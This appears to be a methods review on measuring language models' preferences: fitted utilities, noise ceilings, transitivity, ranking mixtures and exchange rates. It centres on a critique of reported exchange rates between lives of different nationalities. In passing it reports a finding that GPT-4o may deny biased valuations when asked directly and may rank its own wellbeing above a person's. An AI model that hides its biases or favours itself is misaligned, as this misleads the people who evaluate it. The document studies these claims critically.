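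One such rule uses only position. If a study always shows its options in the order of a fixed list and a model always picks the first one, the fitted ranking predicts held-out pairs with 100 per cent accuracy and the model's choices contain no cycles. In a counterbalanced study, researchers can score this rule on the individual answers to see how many they could predict without reading the options.

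Fitted utilities can also score high when a model's preferences depend only on topic. Suppose 500 options are divided into ten topics of fifty, and a model always ranks the topics in the same order but chooses at random between two options on the same topic. Only 9.8 per cent of all possible pairs fall within a topic. With enough data, the utilities predict the other 90.2 per cent correctly and get half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 95 per cent. That is higher than the 92.0 per cent for GPT-4o and slightly higher than the mean of 94.4 per cent in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. These two scores don't show that the models chose only by topic, but they don't rule it out either. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs within a topic would help test this.

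Length and other surface features may also predict choices. To check for length, a researcher can predict each choice from the word counts of the two descriptions and compare the accuracy with that of the utilities. If word counts alone predict 80 per cent of choices correctly and the utilities predict 85 per cent, most of the utilities' accuracy could come from length.

### The best score anyone could get

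Prediction accuracy also has an upper limit, called the noise ceiling. If, for every pair, a model picks the option it prefers 70 per cent of the time, nobody can predict more than 70 per cent of its individual answers, even with perfect knowledge of its preferences.

The ceiling on accuracy rises when researchers score predictions against the majority of several answers, because the majority is less random than a single answer. If the model picks the better option 70 per cent of the time, that option wins six or more of ten answers with probability 0.850, and there is a five-five tie with probability 0.103. Counting half the ties as correct gives a ceiling of 0.850 + 0.051, or about 90 per cent.

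| True share for the better option | Ceiling on single answers | Against the majority of 10 | Against the majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 73.3% | 81.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 90.1% | 96.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

An accuracy of 90 per cent can therefore describe either a model with firm preferences or one that goes against its usual choice three times in ten. Mazeika and colleagues scored their utilities against majority labels, which explains how GPT-4o's accuracy of 92.0 per cent can exceed its average confidence of 90.3 per cent. If they had scored against single answers to the same pairs, no ranking's accuracy could have exceeded the average confidence.

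In practice the true shares are unknown, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. One estimate is the observed share of the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. This is too high, for the same reason that random answers looked 58.7 per cent confident. For pairs with a true share of 70 per cent and ten answers each, it would be about 71 per cent. Another method splits the ten answers in half and uses the majority of one half to predict single answers in the other. This gives about 63 per cent, which is too low. Reporting both estimates gives a range for the ceiling.

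Accuracy has another weakness, which is that it depends only on which option the utilities favour. Say the true share is 70 per cent. A fit that predicts 70 per cent and a fit that predicts 99 per cent are right equally often, though the second is badly wrong about the strength of the preference. Log loss separates them:

log loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability that the model picks the option, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over many answers, predicting 70 per cent gives a log loss of 0.611, the lowest possible for such a pair. Predicting 99 per cent gives 1.389, twice the 0.693 that comes from always predicting 50 per cent.

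A calibration check shows at which predicted shares the errors occur. For example, the researcher takes the held-out pairs where the fitted ranking predicts that the model will pick the favoured option about 80 per cent of the time, and checks whether it did. A study that reports exchange rates needs this check more than one that reports only an order, because exchange rates depend on the size of utility gaps.

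### Cycles and the strength of a preference

Care is needed in taking few cycles as a sign of real preferences, or many as a sign that there are none, though both inferences are common. Autenrieth found 22 cycles in 10,000 random triples, against the 2,500 expected from coin tosses, so GPT-5.1 was clearly not answering at random. But any fixed rule for ordering the scenarios would also have passed this check.

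Cycles can also appear when the model has one stable ranking. Suppose X beats Y 60 per cent of the time and Y beats Z 60 per cent of the time, so that under the Bradley-Terry model X beats Z 69 per cent of the time. A researcher who takes the majority of ten answers for each pair, and settles ties by coin toss, will see a cycle in about 12 per cent of such triples from sampling noise alone. The number of cycles therefore depends on how close the options are and how many answers each pair received.

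Chance levels also differ between measures. The usual measure is the share of all triples that avoid a cycle, and random choices score 75 per cent on it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, count a triple only if its first two comparisons imply an order, as when a beats b and b beats c, and then check whether a beats c. Random choices pass that check half the time, so a score of 75 per cent is well above chance on their measure but no better than chance on the usual one.

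Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. They report transitivity at or near its maximum. But moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third option plainly worse than the other two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two. Transitivity can therefore be nearly perfect even when the size of the utility gaps depends on the menu.

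A stricter condition uses the shares as well as the winners. Write p_ij for the share of answers in which i beats j. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that

p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk) whenever p_ij ≥ ½ and p_jk ≥ ½

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i must beat k at least as often as i beats j, and at least as often as j beats k. Suppose i beats j 90 per cent of the time, j beats k 80 per cent of the time, and i beats k only 60 per cent of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and ranking i first, j second and k third predicts the usual winner of each pair. But given the first two shares, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that i beats k 97 per cent of the time, so no choice of utilities fits all three shares.

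### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this condition to test whether any single ranking could explain a model's choices. They gave seven open models four sets of 50 options. Two sets have correct answers (which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two ask which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Chawla and colleagues asked about all 1,225 pairs in each set, in both orders and with four wordings, and labeled the options with randomly drawn letters.

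They first sorted the options by Borda count, an option's average share of wins against all the others. They then computed the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity:

D = average over triples of max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0)

Each triple is ordered from the highest Borda count to the lowest. In the example with 90, 80 and 60 per cent, the shortfall is 0.30.

Sampling noise makes D positive even for a perfect ranking, so the test needs a baseline for how large D gets from noise alone. Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a share from the gap between two Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. They simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve, computed D for each and counted how often the simulated D was at least as large as the real one.

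The real D was larger than noise could explain in nearly all cases. To rule out effects of wording and position, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each combination of prompt and order. Every such test was significant at the 5 per cent level in all 27 combinations of model and data set they report. The typical excess over the floor was between 1.1 and 9.2 percentage points in 26 of the 27, and 0.02 points in the other, Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. One of the violations is a full cycle. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

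These results are compatible with high held-out accuracy. A shortfall of a few points means that preference strengths aren't additive, but a ranking can still predict the winner of most pairs.

Chawla and colleagues overstate the test when they describe it as excluding every random utility model. Strong stochastic transitivity follows only if all options are equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues let each option have its own spread. Suppose three options have utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, with a spread of 3 for the first and 0.5 for the others. The Thurstone model predicts that the first beats the second 53 per cent of the time, the second beats the third 92 per cent of the time, and the first beats the third only 65 per cent of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the utilities give a single ranking. Unequal spreads can't produce a true majority cycle,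 however, because the option with the higher utility always wins more than half the time.

The Borda count is also a stand-in for utility, and the paper justifies it with an approximation that works best when the utilities are close together. Running the test on simulated answers from one ranking with widely spread utilities would show how often the test rejects by mistake.

### Mixtures of rankings

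Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. Voting theory has long included examples of consistent individual rankings that produce a cyclic group preference. If a third of voters rank X > Y > Z, a third rank Y > Z > X and a third rank Z > X > Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one.

Their mixture model applies the idea to a single language model:

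P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(u_ik − u_jk)))]

The fit assumes that the language model draws ranking k with probability π_k for each answer. With probability α_k, the language model then picks either option with equal probability. Otherwise, it chooses by the Bradley-Terry utilities of that ranking. The fit allows up to five rankings and tends to give little weight to unnecessary ones.

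A mixture of rankings always fits the training data at least as well as a single ranking, so the two must be compared on held-out pairs. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, keeping all answers to a pair together, and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions by squared error, which, like log loss, penalises predicting the wrong strength of preference as well as the wrong winner. The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. It improved predictions most on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and little or not at all on populations and jokes.

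The effective number of rankings is exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), where π_k is the weight on ranking k. It is 1 when one ranking has all the weight. On the Moral Machine, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for human respondents. In the largest group of human choices, respondents protected children and pregnant women, and in a second group they protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled that of the largest group.

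Chawla and colleagues tested whether the fit could recover known rankings by simulating answers from mixtures they had specified. With one true ranking, the recovered utilities correlated almost perfectly with the true ones, and in an example with five rankings the correlation was 0.95. Recovery failed when there were many similar rankings or when most of the answers were coin tosses. These simulations show that the method can find a mixture when there is one. They don't show whether language models contain one, and several of the paper's results make that less clear.

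First, some models fail the test for a single ranking and still end up with one ranking in the mixture. Two examples are Gemma 4 on the Moral Machine, with an excess shortfall of 3.3 points and an effective count of 1.00, and Gemma 3 12B on half-lives. The mixture doesn't describe whatever makes these models fail the test.

The effective number of rankings can also be high where extra rankings barely help. In Chawla and colleagues' table, four of the seven models have between 2.2 and 4.9 rankings on populations, and five models have more than 1.6 on jokes. These figures are hard to square with the paper's explanation that gains on populations and jokes are small because the fits are close to a single ranking. Four of the 29 fits, two of them on jokes, also failed checks that the software had reached a stable solution.

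The two factual sets show that a second ranking can come from confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Cities have only one correct order by population, so these different placements reflect confusion about Denver, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. They interpret multiple rankings on moral questions as plural values, but the statistics look the same in both cases.

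They also note that errors correlated across comparisons could look like a mixture, and that nothing outside the choices confirms the inferred rankings. They suggest looking for confirmation in the models' reasoning or activations. Until someone does, a researcher can test whether the mixture predicts held-out pairs better than the single ranking. If it does, one utility per option leaves out something systematic.

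### Formal tests and random choosers

A more general way to check a random utility model is to measure how far its predicted shares lie from the true ones. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed such a test for models in which every option is equally noisy, including Bradley-Terry. They split the answers to each pair in half, fit the utilities to one half and compute the misfit on the other:

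T = Σ over pairs of [Z(Z − 1) / (m(m − 1)) + F² − 2F · Z/m]

Here m is the number of test answers for a pair, Z is how many of them option i won, and F is the predicted share. The first term in T corrects for sampling variation in Z/m, which would make the simpler measure (Z/m − F)² positive even for a perfect model. On average, that term equals the square of the true share p, so the whole bracket averages (p − F)².

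The fitted utilities also contain some error, so T needs a threshold. Makur and Singh simulated many data sets of the same size from models that have a single utility per option, and set the threshold at the value of T that only 5 per cent of them exceed. They applied the test to public votes on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. When they compared a few chatbots, about 10 per cent of random splits exceeded the threshold, not far from the 5 per cent expected if the model were correct. With 21 chatbots, about 60 per cent did. A scale that fits a small set of options may therefore fail on a larger one.

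Passing this test is weak evidence when there are few answers. If n options are all compared with each other k times, the smallest misfit the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so halving it takes four times as many answers per pair. Makur and Singh also treat "i shown first" and "j shown first" as separate comparisons, so position bias alone can cause a failure. A study of preferences should add a position intercept before attributing a failure to the utilities.

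A model that chooses by coin toss also passes, because equal utilities describe it exactly. Researchers therefore need evidence that the choices aren't random as well as a good fit. If a model decides each pair once by coin toss, its choices will contain no cycles in 75 per cent of studies with three options, 37.5 per cent with four, 11.7 per cent with five and 2.2 per cent with six. The absence of cycles among three or four options is therefore weak evidence of preference. For a more complicated design, researchers can find the equivalent figure by simulating random choosers on the same questions and counting how many pass.

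A model may beat random choosers, fit a single scale and have a fitted ranking that predicts every held-out pair without responding to what the options mean. For example, a model that always picks the longer description would pass all three checks, because its choices would contain no cycles and length would predict its choices between new options. The fitted utilities would look like a set of values, with the outcomes described at greatest length at the top. If one option involved a kayak, adding a sentence about the kayak's colour would raise that option's utility. No way of splitting the original answers into fitting and held-out sets would reveal that length was the reason.

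## Is the measured preference larger than noise, and does it respond to amounts?

Utilities support a claim about how much a model values something only if the difference between them is larger than noise would produce and they rise with the amount on offer. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence about a kayak's colour should not make an option more attractive, but raising a sum of money from $10 to $100 should. A model can pass one test and fail the other. It might firmly favour saving lives in one country over saving lives in another, yet respond almost the same way to 1 life as to 1,000.

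### How large a gap does noise produce?

If a model answers every question by coin toss, its estimated utilities will still differ. These chance differences set the null floor for a utility gap, and they shrink as the study collects more answers. In the design of Mazeika and colleagues, each of the 500 options appears in about 36 pairs and receives about 720 answers. With random pairs and coin-toss answers, each Bradley-Terry utility would have a standard error of about 0.075, and the gap between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.11. The highest and lowest of the 500 utilities would differ by about 0.45 by chance. A gap of 0.3 is therefore good evidence of a difference if the researcher chose the two options beforehand, but no evidence if they are the highest and lowest of the 500.

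A bootstrap estimates the noise from the data. The researcher samples from the data with replacement to make a new data set of the same size, refits the utilities, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting gaps between utilities gives a confidence interval.

The width of the intervals depends on whether the researcher resamples answers within pairs or whole pairs. If a respondent picks an arbitrary winner for each pair and sticks to it, resampling answers within pairs reproduces the same data every time, so the intervals have zero width even though the gaps between utilities are meaningless. Resampling whole pairs avoids this because the utilities then change with which comparisons are drawn for each option.

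Questions with two identical options provide another floor for comparison. Buchanan and Foster test what economists call reflexivity, which requires two labels for the same alternative to receive the same utility. Reflexivity was one of the two weakest results across their twelve models. When A and B have the same text, content can't favour either, so the log-odds of the answer measure only position bias. But such a question can't measure noise in a counterbalanced ranking, because the average over the two orders is 50 per cent by construction.

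A researcher can estimate the noise in a ranking by listing some options twice and comparing each copy with different alternatives. The two copies should receive the same utility, so the gaps between copies measure the noise. If one copy is reworded, the gap also includes the effect of wording. If reworded copies typically differ by 0.4, a gap of 0.3 between two different options could come from their wording.

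Rewording an option can greatly change its measured value. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes an early learned utility function that gave "My cup is half full" a value of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a value of −1.7. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much they would pay for features such as a harbour view. A longer description of the view almost doubled the amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Shortening the description of club access cut its value to almost half for all three. A longer description may also suggest a better view, so this is a less clean test than a pure rewording, but it shows how sensitive such amounts are to wording.

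Shuffling the labels on the options is a third way to find a floor, and it can also test a particular explanation for a ranking. For example, to test whether a ranking reflects only the options' topics, the researcher replaces each option with a random one from the same topic, separately in every comparison, and refits the ranking. If held-out accuracy barely falls, the original ranking contained little information about individual options beyond their topics.

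### Comparing strength across models

A utility gap has no natural unit. In the Thurstone model, multiplying every utility and every spread by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model appears to avoid this because its formula fixes the amount of noise, but the problem only moves elsewhere. Buchanan and Foster show that a language model's one-letter answer follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly if one reads its internal scores for the letters, called logits, as utilities:

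P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) / τ))

Here τ is the temperature, and P is the share among answers that are either A or B. A logit gap of 1 gives a share of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at a temperature of 0.5. A researcher who fits utilities to the answers without accounting for temperature would report a utility gap of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, for the same model and question.

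One common remedy is to rescale each set of utilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) does this before comparing the same model under different personas. Rescaling suits comparisons of what a model ranks high or low, but it removes all information about how strong the preferences are. After rescaling, a model that chooses at random has utilities just as spread out as those of a model that chooses consistently. Setting a zero point doesn't solve this either, because it leaves the scale's unit undefined. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which tests whether exchange rates shift with the setting in which a model works, sets one by assigning a utility of zero to "no change".

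Choice probabilities do have a common unit. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fix the noise at 1 for every option, fit the utilities and compute what they call μ-decisiveness:

decisiveness = average over pairs of |2P − 1|

where P is the fitted probability that the model prefers one option to the other. The measure is 0 if every pair is even, 50 per cent if every pair splits 75 to 25, and 100 per cent if the model never varies. They report intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the options, which show how much the figure depends on the choice of list.

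Nutter and colleagues used the measure to check for damage from training on synthetic documents, invented texts that researchers write to change what a model believes. They compared direct training of the finished model with "grafting", which means training an earlier version and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The table shows decisiveness as a percentage. The DeepSeek figures come from a single training run.

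| Model | Before training | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Direct training roughly halved the decisiveness of the two smaller models. Nutter and colleagues interpret this as a loss of stable preferences. But decisiveness uses the same formula as the extremity index, with fitted probabilities instead of observed shares, so position bias can look like indifference here too. Measuring the lock fraction before and after training would show how much of the drop came from position bias.

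Fitting probabilities to the answers lowers the null floor, the average |2P − 1| that random answers would produce. With twenty coin tosses per pair, the observed shares give a floor of about 18 per cent. Fitted probabilities pool the answers to many pairs, and in a random design the size of Mazeika and colleagues' the floor is about 4 per cent. Reports of decisiveness should therefore include the floor for their own design. Comparisons between two models should use the same list of options, because any model looks undecided when the options are nearly equal.

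*AI Revealed Preferences* uses a similar measure, the average distance of choice shares from 50 per cent. Across 20 models, this distance rose with capability (the correlation was 0.51 for questions from the website Quora and 0.55 for professional tasks). Weaker position bias in stronger models could produce part of such a trend, and the paper checks for this in its results on preference cycles. When it excludes models that choose one position at least 76 per cent of the time, the correlation between capability and cycles is −0.60 for Quora questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the correlation for professional tasks is not statistically significant.

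### Does more count for more?

A preference can be much larger than the noise and still not depend on quantity. The 2020 utility function described above ranked "Everyone on Earth died" above "I got into a severe car accident". Its developers called this scope insensitivity, meaning a failure to respond to how much is at stake. Monotonicity is a weaker requirement, met whenever more of a good thing never ranks below less of it. A model that values 1,000 lives only slightly more than 1 life is monotone but almost insensitive to scope.

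The test is easy to run when an option specifies an amount of some good. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses many such options, including saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a named country. The researcher changes only the number, then checks the order of the fitted utilities and how steeply they rise. The same approach works for burdens, such as giving a model n tasks or 2n.

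Asking a model to choose between $10 and $100 is a weak test of whether its preferences respond to amounts, because the model only has to notice which sum is larger. Fitted utilities depend on an indirect test, which compares each sum with a third option, such as a coffee mug. The model should choose $100 over the mug at least as often as it chooses $10 over the mug.

Models are good at taking amounts into account when the amounts are side by side. When Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investments, the models almost never took one that was worse on both return and risk, so monotonicity was at or near its maximum.

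Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran the indirect test on options from *Utility Engineering*. For each option, they identified the property that makes it more or less desirable and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions. They left out options that could change only in quantity, so these "ladders" vary in intensity. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the steps were in the right order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. They compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 outside statements, collecting ten answers for each order of presentation at temperature 0.

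This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of the seven versions beats one outside statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the share of curves that passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of models' values and that models do not become more coherent as they become more capable. These three models alone are weak evidence for the claim about capability, but they show that the largest model in a family is not always the most consistent.

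The pass rates look worse than the underlying behaviour because a single dip fails a whole curve. If each of the six increases in amount independently had a 90 per cent chance of not lowering the win rate, 53 per cent of curves would pass, which is about the score of GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning. Under the same assumption, the lowest score, 25.3 per cent, corresponds to a chance of about 80 per cent at each increase.

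The test is lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A position-locked model produces a 50 per cent win rate at every step and would score 100 per cent, as would a model that ignores the differences between steps. A model that chooses at random would pass on about 0.2 per cent of curves. Ajayi and colleagues add two measures of trend to help interpret the failures. Interpreting the passes also requires counting how many of them are flat.

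Studies that use money find a weak response to amounts when a model sees one amount at a time. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. It fitted the ratings with a power curve, in which a rating is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent ρ. With an exponent of 1, the rating for gaining £12 would be sixty times the rating for gaining £0.20. Across nine models the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. For GPT-4o mini they were at most 0.03, which makes the rating for £12 at most 13 per cent higher than the rating for £0.20. These are ratings of single amounts, so they don't show that the same models would be as insensitive when choosing.

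A preference that doesn't rise consistently with the amount can also have a sensible cause. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), researchers offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences such as a longer wait. Some models were wary of money that came with no wait, which should have been the best offer. When asked why, they often replied that such an offer was suspicious. Other answers were reasonable. For example, five of the six models required similar sums for waiting an hour and for walking an extra 5 kilometres, which takes about an hour. If a model values a larger amount less, researchers should therefore check whether that amount changes what the model infers about the situation.

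### How a flat response inflates exchange rates

An exchange rate states how much of one good a fitted utility function treats as equal to one unit of another. To calculate it, Mazeika and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different amounts of each good:

U_X(N) = a_X + b_X · ln(N)

Here N is the number of units, a_X is the utility of one unit and b_X is the slope, which measures the response to amounts. (The paper uses the letters a and b the other way round.) Suppose goods X and Y have the same slope b, and let d = a_X − a_Y be the gap between them at equal amounts. The amounts that give equal utility satisfy

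a_X + b · ln(N_X) = a_Y + b · ln(N_Y)

ln(N_Y / N_X) = d / b

N_Y / N_X = exp(d / b)

So the exchange rate depends on the slope as much as on the gap. The table uses a fixed gap of 0.5, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that the language model chooses X over Y 62 per cent of the time when the amounts are equal.

| Slope b | How often 10 units beat 1 unit | Units of Y equal to one unit of X |
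|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 148 |

The preference for X over Y is equally mild in every row. The rate is 148 because the model values ten units hardly more than one, so it takes a very large number of units of Y to make up a small gap. If the study used only amounts up to 100, that rate is also outside the range it tested.

Unlike utility gaps, exchange rates can be compared across models with different amounts of noise, because changing the unit of utility multiplies d and b by the same factor, which cancels in d/b. But anything that weakens a model's response to numbers more than its response to names inflates the exchange rate. This can happen if the model attends more to the country an option mentions than to the number of people.

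A small slope also magnifies statistical error in the estimated rate. If d is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and the slope b is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04, the estimated rate is 12, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 49.

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate between two goods depends on the amounts compared. For example, if a_X and a_Y are both zero and the slopes are 0.3 for X and 0.2 for Y, one unit of X is worth one unit of Y, but 100 units of X are worth 1,000 units of Y. Mazeika and colleagues allow a separate slope for every good and combine comparisons in both directions into one rate, so readers need to know which amounts that rate refers to.

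### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known exchange rates in this literature concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. They also report that it values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. They describe such rates as morally concerning biases that a model may deny when asked directly.

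By the formula above, a rate of 10 means that d equals b times ln(10). In other words, changing the country shifts GPT-4o's choices as much as changing the number of people tenfold. If the slope is 1, GPT-4o would save the Japanese group 91 per cent of the time when the groups are the same size, which is a strong preference. If the slope is 0.2, it would do so 61 per cent of the time, and the more striking fact would be how little it cares about numbers. (These shares use the Bradley-Terry model, but the argument is the same for the Thurstone model.)

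The paper justifies the logarithmic curve by its fit, which is often very good. But a curve can fit closely and still be nearly flat, in which case utility barely changes with the amount. In a public discussion of the paper, one of its authors said that the analysis left out cases with a poor fit. Excluding them is reasonable for computing a rate, but it also removes the goods for which the model fails the test of amounts, so the results should include the number of exclusions.

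Slopes matter most for extreme exchange rates. The paper's chart of exchange rates for the wellbeing of named individuals has a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. With a slope of 0.2, a utility gap of only 2.3 is enough to produce a rate of 0.00001. At that gap, a model picks one person over the other about 91 per cent of the time.

Critics have also questioned how GPT-4o interpreted the question. One argued that asking which implied state of the world it prefers invites the model to compare two pieces of news. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria is partly bad, because it reveals that a person caught a disease that is rare there. The same news from Nigeria is mostly good, since malaria is common there. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news while valuing the two lives equally. The author replied that the experiment refers to terminal illness, which exists everywhere,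 so learning that people have it reveals nothing unusual about a country. This answers the malaria example fairly well, but leaves open whether models make other assumptions about what the world was like beforehand.

The critic also reran the experiment with wording that spelled out the consequences of each choice. The original options mentioned only the people saved. In the new version, the choice was between 600 Christians being saved while 500 Muslims die, and 500 Muslims being saved while 600 Christians die.

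| GPT-4o exchange rate | Original wording | Consequences spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

On the scale of d/b, these changes remove roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the effect. Under both wordings, the model still valued Nigerian lives above Japanese lives and Japanese lives above American lives. The author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities need not match, and that letting the model reason first also brings the rates much closer to 1. If both points are right, the rate of 10 describes GPT-4o's answers to one particular question when it doesn't reason first. The rerun is a single informal replication, and it would take separate values of d and b, not just their rate, to show whether the new wording weakened the response to nationality or strengthened the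 response to numbers.

A model may also answer on behalf of a person, as if giving advice. In a small test, the critic found that GPT-4o mini valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". If "you" suggests a human reader, then a choice in favour of "you" is weak evidence of how the model values itself. This is relevant to the paper's claim that GPT-4o places its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

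The lack of a neutral answer is another possible cause. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares ratings of the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and a four-point scale without one. Ratings were fairly uniform across countries on the five-point scale, but a hierarchy appeared on the four-point scale. This fits the idea that forced answers turn a slight lean into a ranking. If the model's choices also barely change with the numbers, that ranking would then appear as a large rate. But training may also have taught the model to treat the neutral answer as the proper one, in which case the midpoint would hide a lean that affects its other choices.

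The critic noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, and doubted the estimates. The author said these swaps were noise from asking about only a fraction of the pairs, and that the amounts usually appear in the right order when a study asks about every pair. With a standard error of 0.11 on each gap, these two amounts would swap places about 29 per cent of the time if the slope b were 0.2, and less than 1 per cent of the time if b were 1. Frequent swaps between neighbouring amounts therefore suggest that the slope is small compared with the noise, which is when exchange rates are least trustworthy.

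The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4o's answers to this type of question tend to favor some nationalities over others in a fairly stable order. It doesn't support a specific figure for how many lives of one nationality the model treats as equal to one life of another.

### Planting a known preference

Unlike the checks above, a known-answer test shows whether the procedure returns the right answer when there is one. The researcher gives a model a specific preference, through instructions or further training, then runs the full procedure and compares the result with the target. If the procedure ranks the options in the intended order, it recovers the direction of the preference. To check whether it also recovers the size, the researcher compares the measured gaps or rates with the intended ones.

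Buchanan and Foster tested whether a measurement can recover the size of a preference. They describe a model's attitude to risk with a single number and estimate it from choices between investments. One of their example questions offers a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, or a return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If the utility of an investment is its return minus λ times the square of its standard deviation, a model takes the safer option when its λ is above 2.33 and the riskier one when it is below. A single question therefore gives only a bound on λ, and many different questions narrow it down. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards two different levels of risk aversion and recovered both from its choices between investments that were not in the training data.

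This is good evidence that the estimator works when its assumptions hold. The training used the same form of utility function that the estimator assumes, so the test couldn't show how well the estimator works when a model's untrained preferences follow some other form.

Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. On 2,550 questions held out from training, agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2 per cent before training to 90.6 per cent after, so training accounts for about 17 points of the agreement. Agreement with the majority tests only the direction of a preference. Because the training targets were vote shares, comparing shares could have tested its size as well.

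Instructions are an easier way to plant a preference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fits separate utilities to about 6,000 tasks for a model with no persona and for the same model under six personas. The correlations between sets of utilities were all between -0.51 and 0.51, and the "Evil" persona was the only one to correlate negatively with several others. The procedure therefore detects an expected change in preferences. However, a persona has no target utilities, so this can't show whether the changes were the right size.

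Planting a preference by further training can also flatten a model's other preferences, which can distort the test of size. Nutter and colleagues studied training that was not meant to change general preferences, yet it halved decisiveness in two models. If training flattens every preference, the planted gap will look too small even when the procedure measures it correctly. Including options unrelated to the planted preference helps reveal this flattening, because the gaps between them should otherwise stay the same.

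The same method could help settle the dispute over lives. A researcher could instruct a model to treat one unit of X as worth three units of Y, run the exchange-rate procedure and see whether it returns 3. If the model is instead told to value people in all countries equally, the procedure should return 1 for every pair of countries. If the rates still range from 0.5 to 2, then a reported rate within that range is not evidence of bias.

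## Does another way of asking give the same answer?

One way of asking can show that a model picks X in that format, but researchers need at least two to show that the model favours X across formats. They give the same model the same options each way and check whether the rankings agree, usually with a correlation.

Noise limits how high that correlation can go. If one instrument's rankings correlate at r₁ between repeated runs, and the other's at r₂, the two instruments should correlate at no more than about √(r₁ · r₂). Jee and Shaw's film rankings correlated at 0.83 between runs for the least stable model. If a second instrument's runs correlated at 0.50, the two instruments would correlate at only about 0.64 for that model, even if both measured exactly the same preference.

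A high correlation between two methods can also mislead, because both may share a flaw. For example, if the model answers two differently worded forced-choice questions with a letter, a tendency to choose one letter could affect both results in the same way.

### Four studies with conflicting results

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences were coherent, and more so in more capable models. Four other groups, three of which used quite different methods of measurement, reached more mixed conclusions.

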